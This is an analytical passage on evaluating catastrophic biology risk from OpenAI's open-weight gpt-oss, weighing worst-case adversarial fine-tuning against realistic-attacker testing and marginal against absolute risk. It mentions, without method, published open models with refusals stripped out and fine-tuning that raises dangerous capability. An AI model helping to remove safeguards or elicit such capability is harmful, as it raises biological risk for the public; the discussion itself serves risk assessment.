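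Wallace and colleagues also argue that the release would add little to existing risk. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. They did not fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Their argument is about marginal risk, the danger that one release adds, and a small marginal risk doesn't mean the model is safe. If five releases each score 3 points more than the last, the best open model can go from 38% to 53% and cross a 50% threshold without any large step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

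### Whether extreme elicitation overstates the risk

Critics of worst-case testing can argue that few real attackers resemble OpenAI's research staff. An attacker with millions of dollars, a working RL system and biology experts may not need the model's help. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Fine-tuning may also have added some of the ability the test measures.

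The case for testing against realistic attackers is strongest when the model stays on the developer's servers, where ordinary users cannot retrain the weights and the developer can block accounts that make hundreds of suspicious attempts. If the claim is about novices, the test should imitate novices, and AISI suggests taking prompts from recordings of inexperienced users. A developer that always assumed the most capable attacker would restrict useful models to prevent attacks that nobody could carry out. But a realistic test of novices does not bound what the model might do without an attacker, and it assumes that nobody steals the weights.

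The argument is much weaker for public weights because only one person has to do the difficult work. If fine-tuning costs $2 million and whoever paid for it publishes the result, everyone else can download it for almost nothing. People have already published versions of several open models with the refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities could also be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work, so the publisher doesn't need to intend harm. A novice's own budget and skill are therefore a poor guide to what they could obtain.

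The developer also cannot recall the weights when methods improve. If a new scaffold takes a hosted model from 38% today to 53% next year, the developer can strengthen its protections, but it cannot do this for copies of an open model that people already have. The relevant ceiling for an open release is therefore the most that anyone likely to share their work could get from the model while people still use it. That estimate can leave out attackers who could build an equally capable model themselves, since the release gives them little. OpenAI's assumed attacker fits this description fairly well for August 2025, but OpenAI's test could not include training methods and scaffolds developed later.
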